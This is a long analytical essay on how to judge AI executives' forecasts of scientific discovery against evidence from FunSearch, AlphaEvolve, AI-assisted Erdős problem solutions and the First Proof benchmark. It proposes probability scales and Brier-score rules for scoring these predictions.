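Amodei had anticipated much of this in 2024, when he agreed that good data was scarce and that human experiments were slow. But he expected AI to work as a biologist, designing experiments and directing people or robots to run them, instead of merely analysing existing data. He also expected its drugs to work much better than today's, so that smaller and shorter trials would be enough. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how effective the new drugs are, because most of the 14 years will remain if AI only finds drugs no better than today's sooner.

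Leiden's evidence covers only the tools that Vertex tried, and later systems may do better. But it comes from testing, which makes it stronger than Amodei's guess of a tenfold speed-up. The drug makers also have the stronger argument about the deadline. Researchers could test the COVID vaccines quickly because the virus was infecting people everywhere, so differences between the vaccinated and the unvaccinated soon appeared. Alzheimer's and heart disease develop over decades, so researchers would need years to show that even a perfect preventive treatment worked. Doctors would then have to get it to nearly everyone at risk before the disease could largely disappear.

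AI could still greatly accelerate research even if 2036 is far too early for the end of cancer. Neerav Kaushal, who works on AI and molecular biology at Michigan Technological University, told CBS News that AI offers "directional speed", meaning that it helps researchers choose the right target as well as reach it sooner.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of AI companies, said the video's promises "would have made Elizabeth Holmes blush". A jury convicted Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, of defrauding investors.

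### Musk's deadlines

Elon Musk predicts earlier dates than Amodei and hedges less. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", meaning the end of 2025. Fortune (2024) reported that he also expected AI to be smarter than every human on earth within five years. The magazine added that his forecasts are often premature, particularly for products he is trying to sell, and noted that he had once planned for SpaceX to fly to Mars by 2024. Musk named no test for "smarter", so people can dispute whether his 2025 prediction came true.

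Musk was more concrete on 9 July 2025, when xAI presented Grok 4 in a livestream. Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) describes demonstrations in which the model solved an advanced mathematics problem and generated an image of two colliding black holes. Musk said that Grok "may discover new technologies as soon as later this year" and that he would be "shocked" if it had not done so in 2026. He added that it "might discover new physics next year, and within two years, I'd say almost certainly", as quoted by Israel Hayom. The trade magazine R&D World printed nearly the same words.

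Musk made two predictions about technology and two about physics. In each pair, one was tentative with an early date and the other was confident with a later date. Reports differed in which predictions they repeated. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* gave the early dates, with new technologies possible in 2025 and new physics by the end of 2026. Its readers would have seen a much weaker forecast than the one he made.

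Musk's two dates for new physics are also an odd combination. If "might" means 40% and "almost certainly" means 95%, he gave Grok a 40% chance of discovering new physics in the eighteen months to the end of 2026, and a further 55% chance of first doing so in the six months after that. He was probably speaking loosely and hadn't worked out what the two phrases implied together, though he may have expected progress to accelerate sharply.

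Musk didn't explain how a chatbot would make these discoveries. Time (2025) reported that Grok 4 scored 88.4% on a set of graduate-level science questions on which doctoral students typically average 65%. Those questions have known answers, so a high score doesn't show that a system can make new discoveries. Musk said at the launch that Grok had not yet invented new technologies or discovered new physics, but that this was "just a matter of time".

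He predicted that Grok would make the discovery, so a result from OpenAI or Google wouldn't count. The term "new physics" is less clear. Physicists normally use it for something their established theories can't explain, such as an unexpected particle, but on a looser reading, a new solution to a known equation might qualify.

### Hassabis and the general relativity test

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed testing AI for scientific creativity by seeing whether a system could find general relativity from what physicists knew before Einstein. General relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. Researchers would train a model only on text from before a chosen date, ask it for a better theory of gravity and compare its answer with Einstein's.

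The test's judges would know the right answer in advance, whereas experts can take years to work out whether a new AI result is correct, original and important. The test could also count against a company, because the company couldn't excuse a failure by saying that nobody had asked its system the right question.

The test's difficulty depends on the cutoff date for the training text. A model with a 1914 cutoff could be trained on Einstein's unfinished attempts at general relativity, including his realization in 1907 that a person in free fall doesn't feel their weight. A model with a 1904 cutoff would also have to discover special relativity, his earlier theory of space and time. Either model would have access to the mathematics of curved spaces, which Bernhard Riemann introduced in 1854, and to the puzzle of Mercury's orbit, which shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. The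 wording of the question matters just as much, because asking whether gravity might be a form of geometry gives away the main idea.

A failure might be hard to interpret. Far less text exists from before 1915 than developers use to train a modern model, so the AI might fail because it had too little text to learn from rather than because it lacked insight. A pass would be suspect if even a few later documents were included in the training data. The test is also so hard that nearly all human scientists would fail it, and an AI that failed could still make plenty of the "very small discoveries" that OpenAI forecast for 2026.

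Financial Express reports that Hassabis has spoken of a possible "end of disease" within the next decade and suggested that AI could cut drug discovery from ten years to weeks. The article gives no date for either remark, so it isn't clear when the decade ends. The claim about weeks covers only drug discovery, which comes before the human trials that Ricks was worried about.

### Dates, probabilities and tests compared

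Quotation marks in the table again enclose the speakers' own words.

| Date | Speaker and occasion | Key words | Hedge | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Musk, interview reported by Fortune | AI "smarter than any one human" | "My guess"; "probably" | About the end of 2025 |
| October 2024 | Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace* | Powerful AI "as early as 2026" | "could" | None |
| October 2024 | Same essay | 50 to 100 years of biology "into 5-10 years" | "my guess" | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI |
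| 6 March 2025 | Anthropic, submission to the White House | Powerful AI "as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | "could emerge" | None |
| 6 March 2025 | Same submission | Powerful AI "will be built during this Administration" | None | January 2029 |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, post on the submission | Powerful AI "in late 2026 or early 2027" | "we expect" | Early 2027 |
| 9 July 2025 | Musk, Grok 4 launch | "new technologies" | "may" | End of 2025 |
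| 9 July 2025 | Same event | New technologies that are "actually useful" | "shocked" if not | End of 2026 |
| 9 July 2025 | Same event | "new physics" | "might" | End of 2026 |
| 9 July 2025 | Same event | "new physics" | "almost certainly" | July 2027 |
| January 2026 | Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology* | Powerful AI in "1–2 years" | "a decent chance" | January 2028 |
| January 2026 | Same essay | Powerful AI "in the next few" years | "a very strong chance" | No exact year |
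| June 2026 | Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Powerful AI in "a year or two" | "likely", if scaling laws hold | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Amodei on X, reported by CBS News | "possible to cure most human disease" | He "believes" it (CBS News's word) | August 2036 |
| 10 November 2026 | Amodei, investor video | Four kinds of illness "relics of the past" | "I think" | November 2036 |
| 19 November 2026 | Amodei, stock market listing | "a century" of progress "into a decade" | "I believe"; "could" | None |

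Musk's predictions are the easiest to check by date. Two of his dates had passed by early December 2026, and two more fall at the end of that month. Anthropic's first firm deadline is early 2027, and it comes from the company's post, not from Amodei's own writing. Amodei's predictions about disease can't be judged until 2036, and the verdict may depend on whether he said "possible to cure" or "relics of the past".

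No one in the table gave a percentage. Amodei came closest in January 2026, when he expressed different levels of confidence for two periods, although the second has no definite end. Musk did the same for physics, with the strange result described above.

Only Hassabis proposed an experiment that an AI company's system could fail. Amodei defined powerful AI in more detail than Altman ever defined AGI, but he didn't say how many unsolved theorems a system must prove or how hard they have to be.

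## Turning a prediction into a question that can be scored

Even Musk's prediction that Grok will discover new physics, which specifies a system and a deadline, leaves room for argument about what counts as a discovery and who should decide. Two scorers can avoid most of this by settling these details before they know the outcome.

### Seven questions about the wording

American intelligence agencies have the same difficulty with their own forecasts. Their rulebook, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysts to make clear the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome, so that others can later assess their accuracy. (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies.) Predictions about AI need a few more details, which makes seven questions in all:

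1. What is supposed to happen?
2. Whose AI has to do it, and does an internal model count?
3. By what date?
4. How large or difficult must the result be?
5. Who judges?
6. How probable did the speaker say it was?
7. Was it already true when the speaker said it?

A prediction's deadline can be vague. In January 2026, Amodei saw "a very strong chance" of powerful AI "in the next few" years. In a survey of intelligence analysts and policy staff that the CIA published, 19% of respondents took "next few years" to mean two to three years, 30% two to four, and 34% two to five. Amodei's deadline could therefore fall in January 2029, 2030 or 2031. A scorer can give him the benefit of the doubt by using the latest date, as long as they treat every other speaker the same way.

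Internal models are less of a problem when a company publishes a proof, because mathematicians can check the proof without access to the model. They still can't check how many attempts the model needed or how much help it had.

Epoch AI's (2026) test of 68 Erdős conjectures is a working example of good criteria. By about the end of October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of them. Epoch checked the solution dates against the models' knowledge cutoffs, the dates after which a model has seen no training text. The latest cutoff was June 2026, before any solution appeared, so no model could have learned an answer in training.

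Altman's July 2026 remark about the singularity does not qualify under the seventh question. According to Fortune, he said, "This is the moment," so a scorer has no future event to wait for.

### Four measures of a discovery

For these predictions, the hardest of the seven questions is what counts as a discovery. It helps to ask separately whether a result is correct, whether it is new, how much of the work the AI did, and how much the result matters. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write formal proofs, draws similar distinctions.

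Some of the four measures also take longer to score than others. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) points out that a computer can run a program, check a formal theorem or repeat a calculation, but only experts can judge whether a result is new and explains anything. A scorer may know within hours that a proof is correct but wait months to learn whether someone had already published it.

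Tao described both how much of the work on Erdős problem #728 the AI did and how new its solution was. He noted that the AI had received some feedback on an initial attempt. To the best of his knowledge the result was new, although people had found similar results with similar proofs.

The forgotten proofs that Sawhney and Sellke found with ChatGPT fail on novelty, as do the partial solutions to 11 more problems that Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports they found. The same article, in a passage that Human Progress reprinted, reports at least two cases in which a language model produced an original, valid proof with little human input. Those two should be scored separately from the literature searches, even though both kinds of work moved problems onto the "solved" list.

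A result that seems new may also turn out to have been published before. The Decoder reports that Tao has warned that AI systems have several times "solved" a problem listed as open, and someone later found the solution in an older publication. Resolution criteria should therefore specify how long the search for earlier proofs will last and whether finding one late would reverse the verdict.

Tao also warned against using a problem's age as a measure of its significance. A problem may have stayed open for 50 years because nobody paid attention to it. Better signs of significance are whether specialists had tried to solve the problem and whether other researchers use the solution.

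A correct proof that nobody understands is harder to classify. According to Physics World, the mathematician David Bessis has argued that checking AI proofs in Lean may reduce what mathematicians gain from them, because people can't always follow a proof that Lean accepts. Such a proof still establishes that the theorem is true, and a new fact is a discovery, so it would count towards OpenAI's forecast of "very small discoveries". It shouldn't count as one of Altman's "novel insights" until somebody can explain the insight.

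The AI's share of the work is the easiest measure to overstate. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) describes a scale of AI autonomy whose highest level is Level 4, "AI as Research Associate". Even at that level, a person brings the idea or question and outlines a plan. The AI then carries out the experiments on its own, with occasional correction, and the person verifies the results, confirms that they are original and decides which are worth publishing.

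Other researchers ask for more. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) considers systems that decide for themselves what is interesting, and a hypothetical "MathZero" that would have to rediscover mathematics from its foundations. It also suggests training a model on mathematics up to a certain date and comparing its discoveries with what people found next, which is close to Hassabis's test with general relativity. In April 2026, the paper found no generally accepted case of an AI making a mathematical discovery on its own, except by computational search in very restricted domains. OpenAI announced its disproof of the unit distance conjecture the following month.

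Suppose a mathematician spends weeks telling a chatbot which approaches to abandon, and the chatbot then writes a correct and important proof. Whether the chatbot made the discovery depends on who supplied the idea that made the proof work, which a transcript would usually show. If the company keeps the transcript private, a scorer should record the chatbot's contribution as unknown instead of relying on the company's description.

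### FunSearch

Two systems from Google DeepMind show why these distinctions matter for Altman's forecast. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) presented the earlier one, FunSearch, eighteen months before Altman predicted that AI would produce novel insights. FunSearch combines a language model that writes short programs with an ordinary program that scores them.

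They tried it on the cap set problem, which Tao had once called "perhaps my favourite open question". The problem uses a grid of points whose coordinates are each 0, 1 or 2, with arithmetic that wraps around so that 2 + 1 = 0. A cap set is a set of these points with no three in a line. In two dimensions the grid has nine points, and the largest cap set contains four of them. In eight dimensions the grid has 6,561 points, far too many for a computer to try every combination. Mathematicians know the size of the largest cap set only up to six dimensions.

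The researchers wrote a program that ranks the points and adds them one at a time, skipping any that would complete a line. They left the ranking rule for FunSearch to improve. At each step, FunSearch prompted the language model with two of its better rules to produce another. It then ran the new rule, measured the resulting cap set and stored the rule if it worked. To keep the search from getting stuck, FunSearch maintained several populations of rules, and every four hours it replaced the rules in the worse half of the populations with copies of good rules from the other half. The model wrote about a million programs.

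FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, more than anyone had found before, although only 4 of 140 runs succeeded. It also improved the lower bound on a quantity called the capacity, which describes how fast the largest cap sets grow:

C = sup cₙ^(1/n)

Here cₙ is the size of the largest cap set in n dimensions, and "sup" means the smallest number that none of the values exceeds. The 512-point set shows only that C is at least 512^(1/8), or about 2.181, and mathematicians already knew that C was at least 2.2180. So the researchers used FunSearch to look instead for a recipe for combining small cap sets into large ones, which raised the bound to 2.2184. When they read the program that produced this result, they noticed that it treated the coordinates symmetrically in four groups of three. They then restricted FunSearch to symmetric recipes, and the bound rose to 2.2202.

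This was the largest improvement in 20 years, but C could still be as high as 2.756, so the work closed only about 0.4% of the gap. The result was certainly correct, and the model can't have copied it from its training data, because it beat the best known bound. It is less clear how much of the work the machine did, since people chose the problem, wrote the scoring program and spotted the symmetry. Romera-Paredes and colleagues thought the language model used little information about the problem, and described it as a source of varied programs "with occasionally interesting ideas".

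FunSearch's developers nevertheless called the result "a scientific discovery", meaning new, verifiable knowledge about a notorious problem. FunSearch also produced something closer to an insight when they asked it how to pack items into as few bins as possible. A standard method puts each item into the fullest bin that has room for it. FunSearch's rule does so only if the fit is very tight, and otherwise puts the item where it leaves a larger space that a later item might fill. On the largest test, it used 0.03% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79% for the standard method.

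### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind announced *AlphaEvolve*, a more powerful successor to FunSearch, on 14 May 2025, less than four weeks before Altman's essay. AlphaEvolve can rewrite programs hundreds of lines long, whereas FunSearch changed a single function of 10 to 20 lines. It also needs only thousands of samples from the language model instead of millions. In its usual mode for mathematics, it writes programs that search for a solution and scores each program on the best object it finds within a time limit, such as 100 seconds. A single slow request to the language model can thus start a search through millions of candidates using little compute.

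Google DeepMind applied AlphaEvolve to more than 50 open problems. The company says it matched the best known solution in about 75% of them and improved on it in 20%. The most widely reported improvement was in multiplying two 4×4 matrices (square tables of numbers). The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications. Applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49, and AlphaEvolve found a way to do it in 48. Saving one multiplication matters because programmers can divide a large matrix into blocks and repeat the saving at every level.

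Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, doubted in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025) that this was worth much. He pointed out that AlphaEvolve's method uses complex numbers, and that multiplying two of those takes three ordinary multiplications. For ordinary matrices, the true count would be between 50 and 144. He added that much faster methods exist in theory but are completely impractical.

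Davis's first objection soon lost its force. In June 2025, the same month as his comments, Dumas and Pernet (2025) published a version of AlphaEvolve's method that needs only fractions, in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*. In September 2026, *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) presented a version with 48 multiplications and 204 simpler operations. This continued work by other researchers is better evidence of the result's significance than anything available when DeepMind announced it.

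AlphaEvolve's other well-known result is about the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. In 11 dimensions it found an arrangement of 593, though the true maximum could be as high as 868. The Finnish mathematician Mikhail Ganzhinov had reached 592 by studying geometric symmetries, and HIIT's *Researcher cracks new ‘kissing number’ bounds* reports that he also set records in 10 and 14 dimensions. Davis, who described himself as an outsider, thought Ganzhinov's approach was more interesting mathematically and more likely to lead to further progress. So a record set by automated search can be correct and new, yet mathematicians can learn less from it than from a person's slightly weaker result.

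Davis also complained that DeepMind had described only the 13 problems on which AlphaEvolve beat the record, and hadn't said how much human time they took. That November, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) addressed much of both complaints. The team, which included Tao, reported on 67 problems, including the failures. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) counts 23 small improvements, 36 ties and a handful of failures. Gómez-Serrano said an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months, whereas his team, often working outside its own fields, needed a day or two.

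Georgiev and colleagues took a few hours on average to prepare a problem for AlphaEvolve. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which studied how experts use AlphaEvolve, describes people spending "many months" finding the constraints and scoring rules that would guide it to valid solutions. These accounts may both be accurate. Georgiev and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve works best when a program can improve its score in small steps, and experts with less suitable problems would have to do more of the work themselves. So anyone scoring a prediction has to judge AlphaEvolve's share of the credit separately for each result.

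If "novel insights" means correct results that nobody had before, AI systems were producing them by December 2023. Altman could fairly answer that neither system "figured out" anything, since people had defined what a good answer was and the model made guesses until one scored higher. He could add that a larger cap set is a fact, not an insight. But anyone who accepts this answer has to apply the same standard to 2026, so another record from the same kind of search would not fulfill his prediction.

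### From words to probabilities

A scorer can convert the speakers' hedges into numbers for the Brier score using ODNI's published scale, which assigns a probability range to each of seven terms. The table lists the four most relevant terms, with the midpoint of each range and the score that midpoint would receive.

| Term | Range | Midpoint | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
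| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Likely, or probably | 55–80% | 67.5% | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 87.5% | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | 97% | 0.001 | 0.94 |

Altman's "likely" and Musk's "almost certainly" are on ODNI's scale. For phrases that aren't, a scorer has to pick the nearest term. "We expect" and "I think" are reasonably close to "likely". "Pretty confident", "a very strong chance" and being "shocked" if it doesn't happen suggest "very likely". A plain "will" sounds like certainty, and the analysts and policy staff in the CIA survey both put it at 100%. ODNI's scale stops at 99%, so 99% is a sensible figure for an unhedged prediction.

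A scorer shouldn't assign a probability to "could", "may", "might", "maybe", "possible" or "plausible". A person can use any of these words for a 10% chance or a 60% chance. If the event doesn't happen, the speaker can say it was only a possibility, so they shouldn't get credit if it does happen.

Company leaders may not use words like "likely" the way intelligence analysts are supposed to. Altman was writing a blog post, and his "likely" may have meant 90%, or it may have expressed optimism without a specific probability in mind. Even professionals disagree about these words. Respondents to the CIA survey reached a consensus on only 16 of one group of 41 expressions. They put "almost certainly" at 90%, which is below ODNI's range. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, found that official lists of such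 terms vary greatly and that researchers have tested few of them.

*Using Bayesian networks to guide the assessment of new evidence*, a paper about criminal cases, gives a different scale, on which "likely" means 66% to 90%, with a midpoint of 78%. Using that midpoint, a correct "likely" scores 0.05 and a wrong one 0.61, compared with 0.11 and 0.46 on ODNI's scale.

The objection is right that no scale can recover what Altman had in mind. A published scale is still useful because it gives every speaker the same number for the same word, and the scorer can't adjust it after seeing the result. Calculating the score at both ends of the range also helps. With ODNI's range for "likely", a correct prediction scores between 0.04 and 0.20 and a wrong one between 0.30 and 0.64. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25, so a correct "likely" scores better than that and a wrong one scores worse, wherever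 in the range the speaker's belief lay.

Phrases about confidence are also hard to score. ODNI treats confidence as a description of the evidence behind a judgment, separate from the probability of the event, and forbids analysts to put both in one sentence. OpenAI wrote that it was "pretty confident" of more significant discoveries from 2028 because "this is what our research progress appears to indicate". That could describe its evidence, but most readers would take it as a probability, and a scorer should too.

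### Altman's sentence as three questions

Altman wrote in June 2025 that "2026 will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights." In the previous sentence, he wrote that 2025 had "seen the arrival of agents that can do real cognitive work". Customers could already use such agents, which suggests he used "arrival" to mean more than a successful laboratory experiment. He also wrote "systems" and "insights", so a single lucky result might not be enough. A scorer can set a stricter or looser standard for each point.

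A lenient version of the question is whether, by 31 December 2026, any AI system will have helped to produce a correct result that nobody had published before. FunSearch had already done this when Altman made his prediction, so he deserves no credit for a "yes".

The middle version of the question is whether, by 31 December 2026, a released or internal AI system will have found the main idea behind a correct and previously unpublished result in mathematics or science. People may choose the problem, but they may not supply the idea or write a scoring program for that particular problem. The result may be minor, but at least one specialist with no ties to the company must have checked it and be able to explain what is new about the idea.

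The **strict** version of the question is whether, by 31 December 2026, AI systems that outside researchers can use will have found the main ideas behind at least two such results, one of them outside mathematics. Specialists must have seriously attempted both problems before. Independent researchers must have reproduced the results with the same systems and regard the ideas as useful beyond the original problems.

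Some cases need rules set in advance. If a suitable system appeared in late 2025, the middle question should still resolve as "yes", because Altman would only have predicted too late a date. If a company announces a result in the last week of 2026, the scorer should allow time to check it, perhaps until the end of June 2027, before recording a "no".

The three questions can't all have a probability of 67.5% unless Altman thought them equally likely. Anything that satisfies the strict question also satisfies the middle one, and the strict one is usually much less probable. The scorer should therefore apply "likely" to one question and use the others to show how much the score depends on that choice. The middle question is the best candidate because it requires something that hadn't clearly happened by June 2025, and it accounts for the words "figure out" and "insights" without requiring importance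 or public release, which Altman never mentioned.

### Sorting the statements

Some statements can be scored as worded, meaning that fair-minded judges would reach the same verdict once they had converted the hedge into a number. Others can be scored only after the judges agree on what they mean, and the rest can't be scored at all. The percentages in the table are midpoints of the ranges on ODNI's scale, except for 99%, which stands for an unhedged "will".

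| Statement | Class | Reading, or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, October 2025: no GPT-6 for scientific labs before 2026 | As said | 99%; concerns a product, not a discovery |
| Amodei, November 2026: four kinds of illness "relics of the past" by November 2036 | As said | 67.5%; false if any of the four is still common |
| Altman, June 2025: novel insights in 2026 | After a reading | 67.5% on the middle question |
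| OpenAI, November 2025: "very small discoveries" in 2026 | After a reading | 67.5%; as the middle question, but a new fact is enough |
| Altman, December 2025: superintelligence by December 2035 | After a reading | 97%; needs a test of superintelligence |
| Musk, April 2024: AI smarter than any one human by the end of 2025 | After a reading | 67.5%; AI must outperform the best people in most intellectual fields |
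| Musk, July 2025: useful new technologies by the end of 2026 | After a reading | 87.5%; Grok supplies the main idea and people outside xAI use the result |
| Musk, July 2025: new physics by July 2027 | After a reading | 97%; Grok finds something established theories can't explain, and independent physicists accept it |
| Anthropic, March 2025: powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | After a reading | 67.5%; its own definition, with a deadline of March 2027 |
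| Anthropic, March 2025: powerful AI before January 2029 | After a reading | 99%; same definition |
| Amodei, January 2026: powerful AI "in the next few" years | After a reading | 87.5%; deadline of January 2031 |
| Amodei, June 2026: powerful AI by mid-2028 | After a reading | 67.5%; void if the scaling laws fail first |
| Amodei, August 2026: "possible to cure most human disease" by August 2036 | After a reading | 67.5%; cures must exist, even if few patients have received them |
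| Altman, spring 2025: "very large" discoveries in 2026 | Not scorable | "Maybe" |
| Altman, September 2025: discoveries people "cannot make on their own" | Not scorable | "Very plausible"; nobody could show that people would never have made them |
| OpenAI, November 2025: "more significant discoveries" | Not scorable | "2028 and beyond" never ends |
| Park, December 2025: AI "begins unlocking breakthroughs" in 2026 | Not scorable | No way to tell when unlocking has begun |
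| Altman, July 2026: "in the singularity" | Not scorable | About the present, with no agreed threshold |
| Altman, August 2026: AGI inside OpenAI by the end of 2026 | Not scorable | Paraphrase only; outsiders can't test the system |
| Amodei, October 2024: powerful AI "as early as 2026" | Not scorable | "Could" |
| Amodei, October 2024: 50 to 100 years of biology in 5 to 10 | Not scorable | Nobody can observe the century without AI |
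| Musk, July 2025: new technologies in 2025, new physics in 2026 | Not scorable | "May" and "might" |

OpenAI's research intern and automated researcher are not in the table because the company presented them as goals rather than predictions. A judge can decide whether OpenAI met them, but a missed goal can't be given a Brier score.

Only two statements could be scored as worded. One was about when OpenAI would release a product. The other predicted cures, and nobody can settle it before 2036 unless they come early. The predictions of discoveries in 2026 and 2027 can be scored, if at all, only after someone decides what the speaker meant. A reader who disagrees with one of the interpretations above can replace it and recalculate, as long as they choose the new one because it fits the speaker's words and not because of the score it produces.

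## Checking the mathematics claims made up to August 2026

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental AI model had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Each model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42. Olympiad officials graded Google DeepMind's answers, and three former medallists graded OpenAI's.

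Olympiad medals are good evidence that AI models can write proofs, but weak evidence that they can make discoveries. The models' proofs were genuine, but mathematicians learned nothing new from them, because whoever sets an Olympiad problem already has a solution. The organisers pick problems that a gifted teenager can solve within a few hours, so contestants know that a short proof exists. A researcher working on an open problem doesn't know that, and may spend years trying to prove something false. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) calls contest questions "an artificial domain" that doesn't reflect how researchers work. *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* (Harvey, 2026) lists Olympiad medals among the prizes in AI's "safest trophy case".

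### October 2025: ten problems that people had already solved

The first big claim about open problems began with an accurate post. On 12 October 2025, OpenAI researcher Sebastien Bubeck wrote on X that GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search" and had just "solved" (his quotation marks) Erdős problem #339 "by realizing it had been solved 20 years ago". Mark Sellke then posted that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open" and made "significant partial progress" on eleven others, according to eWeek's *GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025).

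Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, passed the news on: "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". He added that they had all been open for decades. Weil had changed Sellke's "listed as open" to "previously unsolved", and most readers would take "found solutions" to mean that GPT-5 had solved the problems itself.

Thomas Bloom, who runs the list, replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had only found published solutions he hadn't known about (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). Bloom also thought the model's literature search was impressive enough without being described as something else.

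Demis Hassabis wrote, "This is embarrassing." Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote, "Hoisted by their own GPTards," a pun on "hoist by their own petard," which means blown up by their own bomb. Both men worked for OpenAI's competitors and had reason to enjoy the mistake, but Bloom's correction was enough to settle the matter.

Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend, only to be smacked down* reported that Weil deleted his post and acknowledged the error, saying he had misunderstood Sellke's post. Other OpenAI employees who had spread the claim apologised. The Decoder also criticised Bubeck for using the ambiguous phrase "found solutions" although he knew what GPT-5 had contributed.

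Weil's explanation is believable, since anyone unfamiliar with Bloom's website could misread "listed as open". But Sellke worked for the same company, so Weil could have asked him before posting.

### The first accepted solutions of Erdős problems

Two months later, a pair of hobbyists made the same kind of mistake. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had dropped out of university, were giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. On Christmas morning, Barreto posted a solution to problem #333, about sums of sets of whole numbers. He believed it was the first time a language model had fully solved an Erdős problem that no person had. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes the episode.

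By 4 January 2026, the pair had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem #728, which asks when certain numbers are divisible by others. This time nobody found an earlier proof. Barreto used Aristotle to formally check the logic, and a software engineer, Nat Sothanaphan, had ChatGPT write up the result.

Users of Bloom's site had reconstructed the intended problem only in the previous few months, which Terence Tao thought was why nobody had published a solution before. Almost nobody could have been working on the corrected version for long, so the solution is weaker evidence of AI's ability than the problem's age suggests.

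Tao soon had enough examples to describe a general pattern. The more of the work the AI did, the easier or less original the result tended to be. He arranged the solutions along a spectrum. At one end, AI systems working alone produced short proofs that mostly followed a standard technique. Next, AI systems modified existing proofs, for instance by completing a partial solution. Then, in collaborations with people, AI supplied crucial calculations or proved key steps, which led to moderately complicated new results. At the other end, people wrote difficult research papers by mostly traditional means and used AI for secondary tasks such as code, references and pictures.

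Exceptions to this pattern appeared within months. Tao called another solution by GPT-5.2 Pro "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of an AI solving an open problem, because its proof was "rather different" from earlier ones. In spring 2026 Price got ChatGPT to solve problem #1196, which concerns the possible size of primitive sets (collections of whole numbers in which none divides another). Mathematicians had looked at the problem before, but Tao told Scientific American that they had all made "a slight wrong turn at move one" (*An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*). Price says he doesn't understand enough mathematics to check such solutions himself. Tao, Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford and other mathematicians wrote the paper with him and Barreto.

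Successes like these were a small share of attempts. Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven built a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems, and The Decoder reports that only 1% to 2% had succeeded, mostly on easier problems. In January a team led by Google DeepMind used Gemini to go through 700 conjectures marked as open. The team reported new solutions to four, two of them partial, and older solutions to nine more. In May another DeepMind team said its best agent had resolved 9 of 353 problems, or 2.5%, at a few hundred dollars each. That rate is more than four times January's, but the two aren't directly comparable because the May team tried only problems that someone had already written in formal logic.

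People were already solving Erdős problems before AI systems began contributing. From the start of 2024 to August 2025, 111 problems on Bloom's site changed from "open" to "solved", between five and six a month, though some of those were rediscoveries too. Anyone who cites the number of solved problems as evidence of AI progress should first subtract roughly this rate.

### First Proof

Even careful tests on Bloom's list cannot rule out that a solution already exists in a forgotten paper. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians tried a different approach, which they called First Proof. They published ten questions from their own research that they had already answered, and kept the answers encrypted for about a week. The proofs had never appeared online or in a talk, so no model could have looked them up.

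The questions were smaller than the famous conjectures. Each had a proof of about five pages or less, and most were lemmas, the intermediate steps in a larger paper. The organisers gave many of them to GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, with one attempt each, and the models struggled. Anyone could then try the questions, but the organisers didn't grade the answers or verify how much help a system had received, so a company's claim about this first batch is weak evidence on its own.

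The second batch, in June, was a proper benchmark. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran every test themselves on ten new problems. They tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three "harnesses", programs that call publicly available models repeatedly and have them check and revise their work. Academic teams from ETH Zurich and Aarhus, UCLA and Princeton built the harnesses. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. Thirty specialists then refereed the solutions as they would for a journal, without knowing which system had written each one.

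For seven of the ten problems, the referees rated at least one system's solution as flawless or needing only minor revisions. For two more, the best attempt needed major repairs. None of the four systems solved the remaining problem, which was in metric geometry. One system solved a problem about random processes with an approach that differed from the human proof and impressed the referees.

The figure of seven out of ten combines the best results of four systems, so it overstates what any one of them can do. But the organisers also made the test harder by choosing problems that several slightly weaker models had failed to solve. Harnesses could improve on the underlying model, but they cost much more to run. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro used $117 worth of computing on all ten problems, and the UCLA harness, which ran on the same model, used $4,799.

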